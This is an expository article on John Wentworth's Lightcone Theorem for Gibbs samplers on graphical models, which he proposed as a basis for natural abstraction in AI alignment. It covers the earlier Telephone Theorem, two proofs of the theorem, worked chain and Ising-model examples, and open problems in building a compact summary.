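# John Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem as a foundation for natural abstraction

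## What problem was the Lightcone Theorem meant to solve?

The Lightcone Theorem is a result about networks of random variables. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), posted it on the forum LessWrong in May 2023. He proposed it as a better mathematical base for his theory of natural abstraction, an attempt to explain why different minds end up with the same concepts and eventually to find those concepts by calculation.

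One of Wentworth's recurring examples is a gear spinning in a gearbox. Averaging the atoms' motion around the axle in any small patch of the metal gives a good estimate of how fast the whole gear turns. The jitter of a particular atom, however, can't be estimated from anything on the far side of the gear. Someone predicting how the gear will affect the machine around it therefore needs to know only a few things, such as its speed, angle and perhaps temperature, and can ignore a vast number of other details.

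The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from cases like this one. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided it into two parts. First, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away has far fewer dimensions than the system itself, and these small summaries are the high-level concepts that people ordinarily use. Second, a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same concepts. Redundancy like the gear's is not enough to establish the second part. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, point out that a weighted sum of the gear's speed and temperature can be read from any patch as easily as the speed can, but hardly anyone would call that sum a concept.

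The natural abstraction hypothesis matters for alignment because of a problem called ontology identification. An AI system that predicts the world well has some model of it, made of internal variables that nobody labelled. Those variables are its ontology, and ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside the AI's model, what human concepts refer to. Agreement about predictions doesn't solve this problem, because two agents can predict exactly the same observations and explain them with different internal variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when one such agent can be sure that its variables are a function of the other's. If the hypothesis is true, an AI probably has something close to the human concept of a gear somewhere inside it, but otherwise there may be nothing to find. Either way, a search needs a definition of "natural abstraction" that someone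 can compute with, and Wentworth's theorems are attempts to supply one.

### Networks, blankets and samplers

We can divide the gear into small chunks and treat the state of each chunk (the positions and velocities of its atoms) as a random variable. If we link the chunks that touch, we get a graphical model, which represents a probability distribution as a network where each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours. Once we know the states of all of a chunk's neighbours, we learn nothing more about it from the rest of the gear, because more distant chunks can influence it only through those neighbours. The distance between two variables is the number of links on the shortest path between them.

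A short chain of variables, A – B – C – D – E, is easier to reason about. The distance from A to D is three. C is a Markov blanket between the pair A, B and the pair D, E, meaning the two pairs are independent once an observer knows C. In the gear, a complete ring of metal around the axle is a blanket between the hub and the rim.

The rotation speed is a latent, a variable outside the observed chunks that accounts for how they are related. All the patches move in step because they share one rotation speed.

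Wentworth uses mutual information to measure how much one variable reveals about another. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. A fair coin toss and a perfect written record of it share one bit. If the record is wrong a tenth of the time, they share about 0.53 bits.

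The last concept needed is the Gibbs sampler, a procedure that repeatedly redraws variables from their distribution given their neighbours' current values. In the chain, one step might replace C's value with a new one drawn using only B and D. Statisticians like the method because redrawing one variable is easy even when drawing the whole network at once is infeasible. If the starting state, X₀, comes from the model's distribution, so does every later state, because each redraw uses the probabilities the model assigns given all the other variables.

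### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth first based the theory on a result he named after telephone, the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) treats the physical world as one large game of telephone.

We can draw a series of blankets, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, around a small region of the network, each enclosing the last and sharing no variables with it. In the gear, these would be larger and larger shells of metal. Each blanket separates its inside from its outside, so M₃ can depend on M₁ only through M₂, just as the third player in the game hears the first only through the second.

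Mutual information with the first message cannot rise along such a chain, so I(M₁; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₁; Mₙ). This is the data processing inequality, which holds because relaying a message, with or without noise, adds no information about where it came from. Mutual information also cannot fall below zero, so if it starts finite, it must converge to a limit. Near that limit, each further blanket removes almost none of it. Information therefore disappears over a long enough distance unless the layers pass it on almost perfectly.

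Perfect transmission turns out to be a demanding condition. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for P(M₁ | Mₙ), the beliefs about M₁ that an observer would hold after seeing Mₙ. Suppose that nothing about M₁ drops out between Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁. An observer who has seen both layers then holds the same beliefs as one who has seen only Mₙ (because Mₙ₊₁ is downstream of it), and also the same beliefs as one who has seen only Mₙ₊₁ (because nothing dropped out). Hence

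fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

In what Wentworth calls a deterministic constraint, some quantity computed from one layer alone always equals a quantity computed from the next layer alone. In the whispering game, the length of the message might be such a quantity, even when the words come out as nonsense. For a sealed box of gas, the blankets can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Chaos soon wipes out nearly all information about the early snapshots, but the energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same from each snapshot to the next. Physicists describe a gas using these variables or equivalent ones.

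*The Telephone Theorem* itself illustrates a loophole with pieces of string. Someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. Each copy has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The person then repeats the process with each new string. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and the original length is not entirely lost, even though no string exactly matches its parent.

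It isn't, because the errors average out. The errors made in round k number 2ᵏ, and each has a weight of 1/2ᵏ in the average of the final strings, so together they add σ²/2ᵏ to the variance of that average. Summed over all rounds this comes to

σ²/2 + σ²/4 + σ²/8 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which approaches σ² and never passes it. However many rounds go by, the strings together are worth a single measurement of the original with an error of standard deviation σ. Had each string produced only one copy, the variance after n rounds would have been nσ², and the original length really would have vanished. The quantity that carries the information here is the average of each layer. Two successive averages are never exactly equal, but the gap between them shrinks, and by the tenth round it is typically about σ/32. The constraint is deterministic only in the limit.

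One reader who worked through the proof commented under the post that the math "seems pretty tautological". On this reading, the theorem says first that P(M₁ | Mₙ) is enough to predict M₁ from Mₙ, which is true by definition, and second that the loss of information must eventually level off, which is true of any decreasing quantity with a lower bound. The criticism is fair as far as the proof goes. The symbol fₙ also makes the result look more like physics than it is. Energy is a single number, while P(M₁ | Mₙ) is an entire probability distribution, and the theorem does not require it to be small. A chain in which every layer is a perfect copy of the previous one satisfies the theorem, with a "summary" as large as the system. Chan, Lang and Jenner accordingly list low dimension among the claims that the theorems do not support, although it is central to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

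Still, the theorem rules out any feature of the far layers that bears on M₁ but that neighbouring layers do not share. A distant observer cannot pick up atomic jitter, for example, because it varies from one shell to the next. The result also suggests a way to look for abstractions that takes less computation. Writing out the joint distribution of a hundred chunks with ten possible states each would take 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Looking for quantities that agree between adjacent layers means solving equations, which is still hard but can be done locally.

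A more practical defect is that the summary depends on the choice of blankets. Drawing them around one tooth of the gear gives a summary of what that tooth transmits, while starting at the hub or slicing the gear in another direction gives a different summary and a different notion of "far away". A concept that changed with every choice of blankets would be a poor candidate for one that all minds share.

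### What survives redrawing

In February 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition that does not mention layers. He reasoned that a good abstraction is redundant, meaning that one can learn it and use it in many places. A piece of information is redundant if one can discard a variable and still recover the information from the others.

The Gibbs sampler does this repeatedly, discarding the state of one patch of the gear and redrawing it given the rest. The new patch turns at the old speed, because the surrounding metal fixes the speed, but its atoms jitter differently. After a great many redraws, every patch has fresh jitter and the gear still turns as it did. Chan, Lang and Jenner write the amount of redundant information as the mutual information between the starting state X₀ and the state that the sampler reaches after arbitrarily many steps. They also note the irony that statisticians ordinarily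 want a sampler to lose all trace of its starting state as fast as possible, while Wentworth is interested in the traces that remain.

The smallest example has two variables, a fair coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is perfect, redrawing the coin given the record gives back the original result, and redrawing the record given the coin gives back the original entry, for any number of redraws. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, the two agree with probability 0.9 and disagree with probability 0.1. With heads scored as +1 and tails as −1, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A coin redrawn from the record has a correlation of 0.8 with the original entry. A record redrawn from that coin has a correlation of 0.64 with the original entry, and each further redraw multiplies the correlation by another 0.8. After ten redraws it is about 0.11, so the latest value matches the original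 entry 55% of the time, little better than guessing. After a hundred it is around two parts in ten billion.

If each resampling step loses a little information, eventually none of it remains. Taken literally, the definition is also too broad. If the sampler redraws one variable at a time, a fact stored in just two places survives forever, but not every such pair should count as a natural abstraction. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest redrawing several variables at once, so that only information present in many places survives.

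The new definition improved on the Telephone Theorem because one summary works for every choice of blankets. If a quantity travels a long way through a sequence of nested blankets, then by the earlier argument an observer can compute it from any one of the distant layers. If a single variable is then redrawn, it lies in at most one blanket, because the blankets do not overlap, and all the other layers still determine the quantity. The redrawn value has to agree with them, so the quantity survives this redraw and, by the same reasoning, the next. Redrawing therefore preserves anything that any sequence of blankets can carry to unlimited distance, and an observer who knows everything it preserves can, in the limit, learn nothing more about one region from another far away. For the gear, once the rotation speed is known, the rattling of one chunk gives no information about the rattling of a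 distant one.

That argument is a sketch. Chan, Lang and Jenner proved the Telephone Theorem in full, but they left this argument informal and said they could not be sure it would work.

### The trouble with infinity

Both results describe what happens in a limit. The Telephone Theorem requires an infinite sequence of blankets, and the resampling argument requires running the sampler forever on an infinite network. The network must be infinite because in a finite one where every combination of values has some chance of occurring, a sampler that runs long enough loses all information about its starting state, as in the noisy coin example.

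The order in which the two limits are taken matters. Suppose we have n independent measurements of a stick's length, each with an error of standard deviation σ, and no useful prior knowledge of the length. Each round of resampling redraws the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length. Each of these two steps adds a random shift of about σ/√n, so after t rounds the average of the measurements has drifted roughly σ√(2t/n) from where it began. With 10,000 measurements, the drift is 0.14σ after 100 rounds, so the average is still a good estimate of the original length, but after a million rounds it is 14σ. If the number of rounds goes to infinity first, no information about the original length survives, whereas if the number of measurements does, the length can still be recovered after any finite number of rounds. Wentworth knew this and wrote that he would mostly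 ignore such subtleties, hoping that a mathematician would tidy up after him.

This is a substantive problem for a theory of everyday concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner observe that the gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away. In another galaxy, noise has drowned it out, and at the heat death of the universe it is certainly irrelevant. Taken literally, a theorem about unlimited distance would exclude the gear's speed, the example that motivated it.

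Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does theoretical work on AI alignment, made the same point in a March 2023 review of Wentworth's research. Soares liked the aim. He too had hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" would turn out to be like the energy of a gas, a quantity that even a superintelligence would have to use if it could not simulate every particle. But when he tried the mathematics on small cases, he found that it applied only to infinitely many variables, whereas real collections of objects such as windows are finite. He also built an infinite example in which the mutual information in the limit differed from the limit of the mutual information in the finite approximations, so one could not use the infinite result even as a guide to large finite systems. He remarked that physicists often use formulas that work well in finite approximations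 and break down at infinity, whereas Wentworth's worked at infinity and broke down in finite approximations.

The obvious repair is to replace "exactly" with "approximately" and keep track of the errors. Wentworth found that this gave rather weak results, as a simple count might lead one to expect. Suppose the first two blankets share 1,000 bits and 50 more blankets follow. The total loss cannot exceed 1,000 bits, which guarantees only that at least one of the 50 steps loses no more than 20. We don't know which step that is, and the next one could lose far more. Even a 20-bit loss can matter, since 20 bits are enough to distinguish a million possibilities.

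Replying to Soares's review, Wentworth conceded that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty of extending the results to finite approximations". Seven weeks after the review appeared, he posted the Lightcone Theorem, which holds exactly after a finite number of sampling steps.

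## What does the theorem say, and why is it true?

Wentworth published *The Lightcone Theorem* on 15 May 2023 under the username johnswentworth. He thanked David Lorell, later his co-author on *Natural Latents*, for contributing as the ideas developed.

The set-up is a graphical model and a Gibbs sampler. Draw a starting state X₀ from the model's own distribution, run the sampler for T steps, and call the final state X. The theorem says that, given X₀, any sets of variables in X that lie at least 2T links from one another are independent. If R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ stand for the final values in m such regions, then

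P(R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ | X₀) = P(R₁ | X₀) · P(R₂ | X₀) · … · P(Rₘ | X₀).

This is an exact equality, and it holds for every T and for networks of every size.

A step here can redraw many variables at once, provided that no two of them are neighbours. For example, the noisy coin and record have a correlation of 0.8. If the sampler redrew both at once, each from the other's old value, the new pair's correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which doesn't match the model. Variables that aren't neighbours can be redrawn together because they are independent once all the others are known. *What can be sampled locally?* (Feng, Sun and Yin, 2017) proves that, for a sampler of this kind, redrawing such groups in parallel leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

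Without parallel steps, the theorem would apply to almost nothing. In a chain of 100 variables, a sampler that redraws one variable per step needs 100 steps to reach them all. The theorem would then apply only to variables at least 200 links apart, and the chain has none. A sampler that redraws all the odd-numbered variables and then all the even-numbered ones needs only two steps. More generally, if no variable has more than d neighbours, d + 1 steps are enough to redraw a network of any size.

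In directed models, where arrows run from causes to effects, two parents of a common child also count as neighbours. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and a third writes down whether the results match. The tosses are independent, but once we know what the third person wrote, either toss determines the other. A sampler therefore can't redraw one coin without using the other's result, so the two must be linked.

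The order of redrawing must be fixed in advance, a condition Wentworth's wording leaves implicit. Suppose instead that the sampler picked a single variable at random and redrew only that one. An observer who knew X₀ and saw that a variable at one end of the network had changed would know that every variable at the other end still had its old value. The two ends would then be dependent, however far apart they were.

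The name comes from relativity, where the light cone of an event contains everything that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. In the sampler, a redrawn value depends only on its neighbours, so the effect of a change spreads by at most one link per step. Time here is the sampler's step count. A gear's atoms don't go through Gibbs steps, and the model might describe the gear at a single instant. One commenter on the post found it suggestive that both the sampler and physics have a speed limit on causal influence. Physics helps explain why a model of the gear has only local links, but the speed limit comes from the sampling procedure and would also hold for a network of exam results.

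### Wentworth's proof

The shell of a region R is the set of variables exactly T links away from it. Wentworth imagines a second sampler, identical to the first except that it never redraws the shell. He writes this with do(), the causal inference notation for setting a variable by intervention.

In the frozen sampler, the shell keeps its starting values throughout, so X₀ determines the shell at every step. Every path from the inside to the outside passes through the shell, so redraws on each side use only that side's values and the known shell values. The final values on the two sides are therefore independent given X₀. Wentworth draws the shell's history as the wall of a hollow cylinder standing on the starting state, with R inside it.

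The remaining step is to show that freezing the shell doesn't change R or the variables 2T or more links from it. If both samplers start from the same state and use the same random numbers, then after step 1 they can differ only in the shell. After step 2 they can also differ in the shell's neighbours, and after step T they can differ only within T − 1 links of the shell. R and the distant variables are all at least T links from the shell, so they end with the same values in both samplers. R is independent of the distant variables given X₀ in the frozen sampler, so the same is true in the real one.

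We can extend the argument to more than two regions by repeating it. For three regions, the first application proves that R₁ is independent of R₂ and R₃ taken together, and the second proves that R₂ is independent of R₃.

### A shorter proof

Another commenter asked whether the proof needed to be so complicated. They suggested a simpler argument, that influence moves at most one link per step, so a single event can't affect two variables at distance D from each other until about step D/2. Wentworth agreed that this would probably work, and it does once the randomness is written out explicitly.

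Each redraw can use a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the neighbours' current values give a variable a 90% chance of being +1, the redraw sets it to +1 when the number is below 0.9 and to −1 otherwise. Given X₀, these random numbers, or draws, determine the whole final state.

A variable's final value can depend on its own draw at step T, on draws up to one link away at step T − 1, and so on back to step 1, where the relevant draws lie up to T − 1 links away. A draw that affects two regions must therefore lie within T − 1 links of both, so the regions can be at most 2T − 2 links apart. Regions 2T links apart share no draws. Given X₀, their final values are independent because they depend on separate sets of independent draws, and this holds for any number of regions at once.

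The shorter proof also gives a slightly stronger result, since a distance of 2T − 1 is enough. For example, after one step even neighbours are independent given X₀.

### A chain of five variables

For example, the variables in a chain 1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 5 could each be +1 or −1 with equal probability and match each neighbour with probability 0.9. Neighbours then have a correlation of 0.8, and correlations multiply along the chain, so variables 1 and 5 have a correlation of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

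With T = 2, the sampler redraws variables 2 and 4 in the first step, then 1, 3 and 5 in the second. Variables 1 and 5 are four links apart, which is exactly 2T.

Suppose variables 1, 3 and 5 start at +, − and −. The starting values of 2 and 4 don't matter, because the sampler replaces them before using them. Variable 2 has one neighbour of each sign, so it is equally likely to become + or −. Variable 4 has two negative neighbours, so it becomes − with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. In the second step, the sampler redraws 1 using the new value of 2, 5 using the new value of 4, and 3 using both.

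The final value of variable 1 depends on the draws for variables 2 and 1, and the final value of variable 5 depends on the draws for variables 4 and 5. The two values share no draws, so they are exactly independent given the starting state. Learning the final value of variable 1 leaves the probability that variable 5 is − at 0.89.

Variables 1 and 3 are only two links apart, and they share the draw for variable 2. If variable 2 comes out +, variable 1 averages 0.8 and variable 3 averages about 0.01. If variable 2 comes out −, the averages are −0.8 and about −0.96. The two cases are equally likely, so the covariance is half the gap between variable 1's averages times half the gap between variable 3's, which is 0.8 × 0.49, or about 0.39. At this distance, the variables are still strongly dependent even when the starting state is known.

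The correlation of 0.41 between variables 1 and 5 must therefore come entirely from the starting state, and we can check that it does. Write x₁, x₃ and x₅ for the starting values. Given these, the final value of variable 1 averages k(x₁ + x₃) and that of variable 5 averages k(x₃ + x₅), where k = 0.64/1.64, or about 0.39. Across all starting states, the covariance of these two averages is

k² × (0.64 + 0.41 + 1 + 0.64) ≈ 0.41.

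The four terms in the brackets are the average values of x₁x₃, x₁x₅, x₃² and x₃x₅. The starting state accounts for the whole correlation, partly because both ends depend on x₃ and partly because the starting values were themselves correlated.

### Why the sampler must start in equilibrium

Neither proof used the distribution of X₀, so independence given the starting state holds wherever the sampler begins, as Wentworth confirmed when a commenter asked. Without the equilibrium condition, however, the sampler's output may not follow the model's distribution.

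Suppose the five-variable sampler always starts with every variable at +. X₀ is then constant, so variables 1 and 5 are independent after two steps even without conditioning on it. Each is + with probability 0.89, whereas in the model each is + with probability 0.5 and the two have a correlation of 0.41. The theorem would still hold for this output, but the output would not follow the model's distribution.

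Running the sampler for long enough would bring the distribution right from any start, but only by erasing the start. Drawing X₀ from the model avoids this trade-off, because every later state then has the right distribution too. The model's distribution becomes an average over starting states:

P(X) = Σ P(x₀) P(X | x₀), summed over all starting states x₀.

The commenter still objected that the distribution of X given one particular X₀ differs from the model's. Their example was a variable A, equally likely to be 0 or 1, whose value is copied perfectly along a chain of more than 2T links to a variable B. In the model, B is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but given the starting state, B's final value is certain. The commenter concluded that X₀ could not be a latent that generates X.

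Wentworth answered with the example of a die of unknown bias. Given the bias, the rolls are independent and follow the distribution for that bias. Only the average over all possible biases has to match what we believed before we learned the bias. The reply is correct, since a latent that left every distribution unchanged would explain nothing. X₀ plays the role of the bias, but conditioning on it makes only distant variables independent.

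### Is it obvious?

Wentworth wrote that the result surprised him. A year earlier he would have expected it to hold approximately for large T, but certainly not exactly for finite T. The same commenter was puzzled by his surprise, arguing that if two sets of variables are so far apart that only X₀ could have affected both, they are of course independent given X₀.

Wentworth agreed that this was basically the whole argument and called it "pretty obvious once you see it". He said the hard part was knowing what to look for, which is believable because his main foundation for about a year and a half had been the Telephone Theorem, which concerns only infinite limits. That explains why the result was hard to find, but the mathematics is standard in at least two other fields.

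In computer science, Feng and colleagues studied networks of processors, one for each variable, that exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds. Each processor has its own source of random numbers. After t rounds, the outputs of any two processors more than 2t links apart are independent, which they state in one line without a separate proof. They use this fact to show that some tasks need many rounds. One such task is to colour a path of n points at random with three or more colours, so that no two neighbours match and every valid colouring is equally likely. Distant points in such a colouring are slightly correlated, and to reproduce those correlations the processors need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as log n. For some other models, the number grows in proportion to the width of the whole network.

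Like the five-variable sampler that always starts at +, those processors have no shared random starting state, so the long-range correlations never appear. Wentworth's sampler succeeds because X₀ already contains them. The limitation was known: local randomness can't supply these correlations, so the starting state has to. Wentworth's contribution was to treat that state as a candidate for the information that matters at a distance.

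The same reasoning appears in work on circuits. *Experimentally Testable Quantum Advantage in Shallow Circuits* (2026) includes a proof that if each gate connects only points within distance r, an output after D layers depends only on inputs within distance rD. A Gibbs sampler is a randomised circuit of this kind, with r = 1 and D = T. *Classical simulation of peaked shallow quantum circuits* (2023) uses the term "lightcone-separated" for groups of outputs that share no inputs. In a circuit with d layers of two-qubit gates and a fixed starting state, each measured bit is independent of all but at most 2²ᵈ of the others. For three layers, this limit is 64, regardless of the number of qubits.

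Physicists have a weaker version for quantum systems that evolve in continuous time. Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved the first Lieb-Robinson bound in 1972. *Lieb-Robinson Bounds and Quasi-locality for the Dynamics of Many-Body Quantum Systems* (2010) explains that such systems have no strict equivalent of the speed of light, even when particles interact only with their nearest neighbours. They have an approximate light cone, and *Application of the theory of C*-algebras to the emergence of hydrodynamics* (2026) describes the corrections to it as exponentially small.

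Wentworth's cone is exact because his sampler moves in discrete steps. If each variable were redrawn at random moments in continuous time, a quick run of redraws could carry an influence across any number of links in an arbitrarily short time. The chance would be tiny but not zero, so the theorem would hold only approximately.

### Compared with the earlier results

The theorem differs from the Telephone Theorem and the resampling argument in what it assumes and in what an observer has to know.

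| | Telephone Theorem | Resampling argument | Lightcone Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | An infinite sequence of blankets | An infinite network and endless redraws | A network of any size and T steps |
| Independence | In the limit of great distance | In the limit of great distance | Exact from 2T links |
| What the observer must know | Whatever distant layers all share | Whatever survives every redraw | The whole starting state |
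| Same for every choice of regions? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size of that knowledge | No general limit below the size of the system | No general limit below the size of the system | One value for every variable |

The first two rows answer Soares's complaint that the mathematics worked only at infinity. For a finite gear, the Lightcone Theorem specifies which patches are independent after T steps and what an observer has to know for them to be independent. The Telephone Theorem can't do this even under more favorable assumptions. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* restates it for variables defined on a single finite set of possible outcomes. In that setting mutual information can take only finitely many values, so it must stop decreasing at some layer, but the theorem gives no way to tell which one.

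The theorem is weaker on the last row. Knowing enough about a system always makes its parts independent. With T = 0, the final state is the starting state, and every variable is trivially independent of the rest once we know all of them. The chain of perfect copies has the same problem for every T, because the sampler never changes anything. Even in the noisy chain, someone who wanted only to separate variables 1 and 5 could ignore the sampler and learn the value of variable 3, which is a Markov blanket between them. X₀ works for all sufficiently distant regions at once, without anyone choosing a blanket, but it contains as many values as the network has variables, so it is no smaller than the system it is supposed to summarise.

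## How much of the starting state can be thrown away?

Much of X₀ has no effect on the sampler's output. In the five-variable chain with T = 2, for example, the starting values of variables 2 and 4 make no difference. Wentworth defines a summary, Λ, that contains only the part of X₀ that makes a difference:

Λ(X₀) = the function that gives ln P(X = x | X₀) for every possible final state x.

Λ is therefore a list of log-probabilities, one for each possible final state of the sampler. Two starting states have the same Λ exactly when they lead to the same distribution over final states. The logarithm is a convenience, since the log-probabilities of independent regions add.

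Λ loses nothing relevant, because P(X | X₀) is everything that X₀ reveals about X. The theorem still holds with Λ in place of X₀, because all starting states with the same Λ give the same distribution of X, and distant regions are independent in that distribution. Λ is also minimal, meaning that any summary F(X₀) that preserves everything relevant to X contains at least as much information as Λ. Anyone who knows F(X₀) can work out P(X | X₀), and hence Λ.

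### Seven classes of starting state

The chain has 32 possible starting states, but only variables 1, 3 and 5 matter, which leaves eight patterns. The sampler redraws variable 2 using only the sum x₁ + x₃, because one neighbour of each sign gives it a 50% chance of being +, regardless of which neighbour is +. It redraws variable 4 using only x₃ + x₅. Everything after that depends only on the new values of variables 2 and 4, so Λ amounts to these two sums.

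| Starting values of 1, 3 and 5 | x₁ + x₃ | x₃ + x₅ |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 2 | 2 |
| + + − | 2 | 0 |
| − + + | 0 | 2 |
| + − + or − + − | 0 | 0 |
| + − − | 0 | −2 |
| − − + | −2 | 0 |
| − − − | −2 | −2 |

The patterns + − + and − + − are exact opposites, but they have the same effect on the output, so there are seven classes.

This reduction from 32 states is smaller than it sounds because most of the 32 are rare. Specifying X₀ takes 2.88 bits on average, and specifying Λ takes 2.33. X₀ and the final state share only 1.16 bits of mutual information. Specifying Λ takes twice that many bits because Λ separates any two starting states whose effects differ even slightly.

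Running the sampler for longer doesn't shrink the exact summary, Λ. Each further sweep (one redraw of 2 and 4, then one of 1, 3 and 5) brings the seven output distributions closer together but never makes two of them identical. After ten sweeps, X₀ and the final state share only about 0.05 bits of information, but Λ still has seven classes and takes 2.33 bits to specify, so a small summary would have to be approximate.

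### Choosing T

At T = 0, Λ specifies the whole system. A summary should discard information, and by the data processing inequality each extra step can only reduce the mutual information between X₀ and X. But each extra step also requires the regions the theorem covers to be two links further apart. Once 2T exceeds the network's diameter, the largest distance between any two variables, the theorem as Wentworth states it no longer covers any regions. In the five-variable chain, the limit is T = 2. A useful T exists only if the sampler erases the unimportant details before T exceeds half the diameter.

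Whether it does depends on the system, as the two-dimensional Ising model shows. This standard model of a magnet is a square grid of sites that each take the value + or −. Each site tends to match its four neighbours, more strongly at lower temperatures. Below a critical temperature, one value dominates a large grid. Physicists call the average over all sites the magnetisation.

*Polynomial mixing for 2D Ising with plus boundary conditions* (Ganguly and Gheissari, 2026) reviews how quickly a Gibbs sampler reaches equilibrium on an n × n grid, where one unit of time is one redraw per site on average. Above the critical temperature, it takes time proportional to log n from any starting state. For n = 1,000, log n is about 7, while opposite corners of the grid are 1,998 links apart. So unless the temperature is close to critical, T can be large enough to erase X₀ almost completely and still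 small enough for the theorem to cover distant regions. But then there is almost nothing left to put in Λ, because correlations at high temperature fall off exponentially with distance and far-apart sites were already nearly independent.

Below the critical temperature, the time is exponential in n, because the sampler has to pass through very improbable mixtures of + and − to get from a mostly + grid to a mostly − one. Goldfeld, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2018) proved in *Information Storage in the Stochastic Ising Model* that, at low enough temperatures and with a start drawn from equilibrium, the starting and later states eventually share at most about one bit. That bit is the direction of the magnetisation, which can be read from any large patch of the grid, much as a gear's rotation can be read from a patch of the gear.

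However, the proof by Goldfeld and colleagues applies only after a number of redraws per site that grows faster than any power of n. By then 2T far exceeds the diameter of a large grid, so the theorem covers no regions. Ganguly and Gheissari have since proved a much faster result for a grid whose surroundings are fixed at +, which removes the choice of direction. The sampler then reaches equilibrium in a time bounded by a power of n, but from the worst start it still needs roughly n² or more, which is also too long.

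The details of a typical starting state may fade faster. Ganguly and Gheissari also show that, on an infinite grid where + dominates, the covariance between a site's value and its value after time t is at most Ce^(−tᶜ), for some positive constants C and c. If all the details of a finite grid faded together at this rate, the direction of magnetisation would soon be nearly all that mattered in Λ, with T still well below n. But the result covers one site at a time, and small dependences across many sites could add up. These samplers also redraw sites at random moments, whereas the theorem needs a fixed order, so the times are only a guide.

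The requirement that X₀ come from the model's own distribution also matters here. Goldfeld and colleagues found that someone who prepares the grid by hand can write data into it as stripes, about one bit per stripe, and read most of the data back after a time that grows exponentially as the temperature falls. A 1,000 × 1,000 grid has room for hundreds of such stripes, but a typical equilibrium state contains none.

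### Keeping only the slow patterns

Wentworth labels everything after the proof as more speculative, and he lists finding an approximate Λ and representing it efficiently as the two main open problems. For the approximation, he starts with the sampler's transition matrix, which lists the probability of going from each state to every other. Its eigenvectors are patterns of probability that a sweep only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. After t sweeps, the factor is the eigenvalue to the power t, so patterns with eigenvalues near 1 last and the others quickly vanish. The approximation could keep only the patterns that last.

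This works well in the five-variable chain. The 32 × 32 matrix has only four nonzero eigenvalues: 1, 0.87, 0.39 and 0.34. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the model's own distribution, which is the same for every start. The 0.87 pattern depends on the start only through the sum x₁ + 2x₃ + x₅. Over ten sweeps this pattern shrinks to about a quarter of its strength, while the remaining two shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of theirs. So this sum, which has only five possible values, can replace the seven classes with almost no loss.

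By then, though, T is 20 and the theorem covers no pair of variables in the chain. The theorem does cover a pair at T = 2, but the approximation fails badly there. Suppose variables 1, 3 and 5 all start at +. If we keep only the two slowest patterns, we get a probability of −0.08 that variables 2 and 4 both end at −, while the true value is about 0.00015. Λ is a list of logarithms, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Wentworth made a similar complaint, that logs "blow up" when probabilities are close to zero.

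He therefore considered decomposing the matrix of log-probabilities. That avoids negative probabilities, because the exponential of any real number is positive. But the ordinary matrix was attractive because running the sampler longer just raises its eigenvalues to higher powers. The log matrix has no such rule, since the probability of getting from one state to another in two sweeps is a sum over all the states in between. Wentworth was still looking for theorems to justify using the log matrix. Both matrices also need a row for every state of the system, and 100 two-valued variables have about 10³⁰ states.

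### Large regions with gaps between them

Another proposal borrows a habit from statistical physics. Choose regions R₁, …, Rₘ that are at least 2T apart but large enough to contain most of the variables. Wentworth calls them mesoscale regions, meaning that they are much bigger than a single variable and much smaller than the system. The theorem then gives, exactly,

ln P(R₁, …, Rₘ | Λ) = ln P(R₁ | Λ) + … + ln P(Rₘ | Λ).

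Wentworth then treats this sum as if it were ln P(X | Λ) for the whole system, a step he calls "extremely sketchy".

On a square grid with T = 10, the gaps must be 19 sites wide, so square regions have to be about 350 sites across to cover 90% of the grid. The omitted tenth of the sites might contribute a tenth of the total log-probability. An error of that size could be tolerable for an average such as energy per site, but if the log-probability of a state is around −100,000, it changes the probability by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Larger regions reduce the error, but they also make each term in the sum harder to compute, because it describes a bigger piece of the system.

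### When does a small summary have a simple form?

The third ingredient is a generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a result from the 1930s about when data can be compressed. Suppose we have many independent draws from the same distribution, which depends on an unknown parameter θ. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the draws that contains everything they reveal about θ. For a normal distribution, the sum of the draws and the sum of their squares are enough (along with the number of draws), whether there are ten draws or ten million. For most distributions, the summary has to grow with the data. As *KPD is a weak obstruction* explains, a summary of fixed size exists only for exponential families, distributions of the form

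P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The summary is then the sum of g(x) over all the draws. The theorem needs some technical conditions. For example, the largest draw is a complete summary for a uniform distribution between 0 and θ, which isn't an exponential family, but there the range of possible values itself depends on θ.

Wentworth's version allows variables to differ from one another and interact, as long as they form a sparse network once θ is known. If a D-dimensional summary is enough, nearly all the variables must follow the exponential form. In a directed network where no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. With k = 6 and D = 10, a million variables could include at most 359 exceptions. *Natural Abstractions* gives a formal proof, apart from some regularity conditions.

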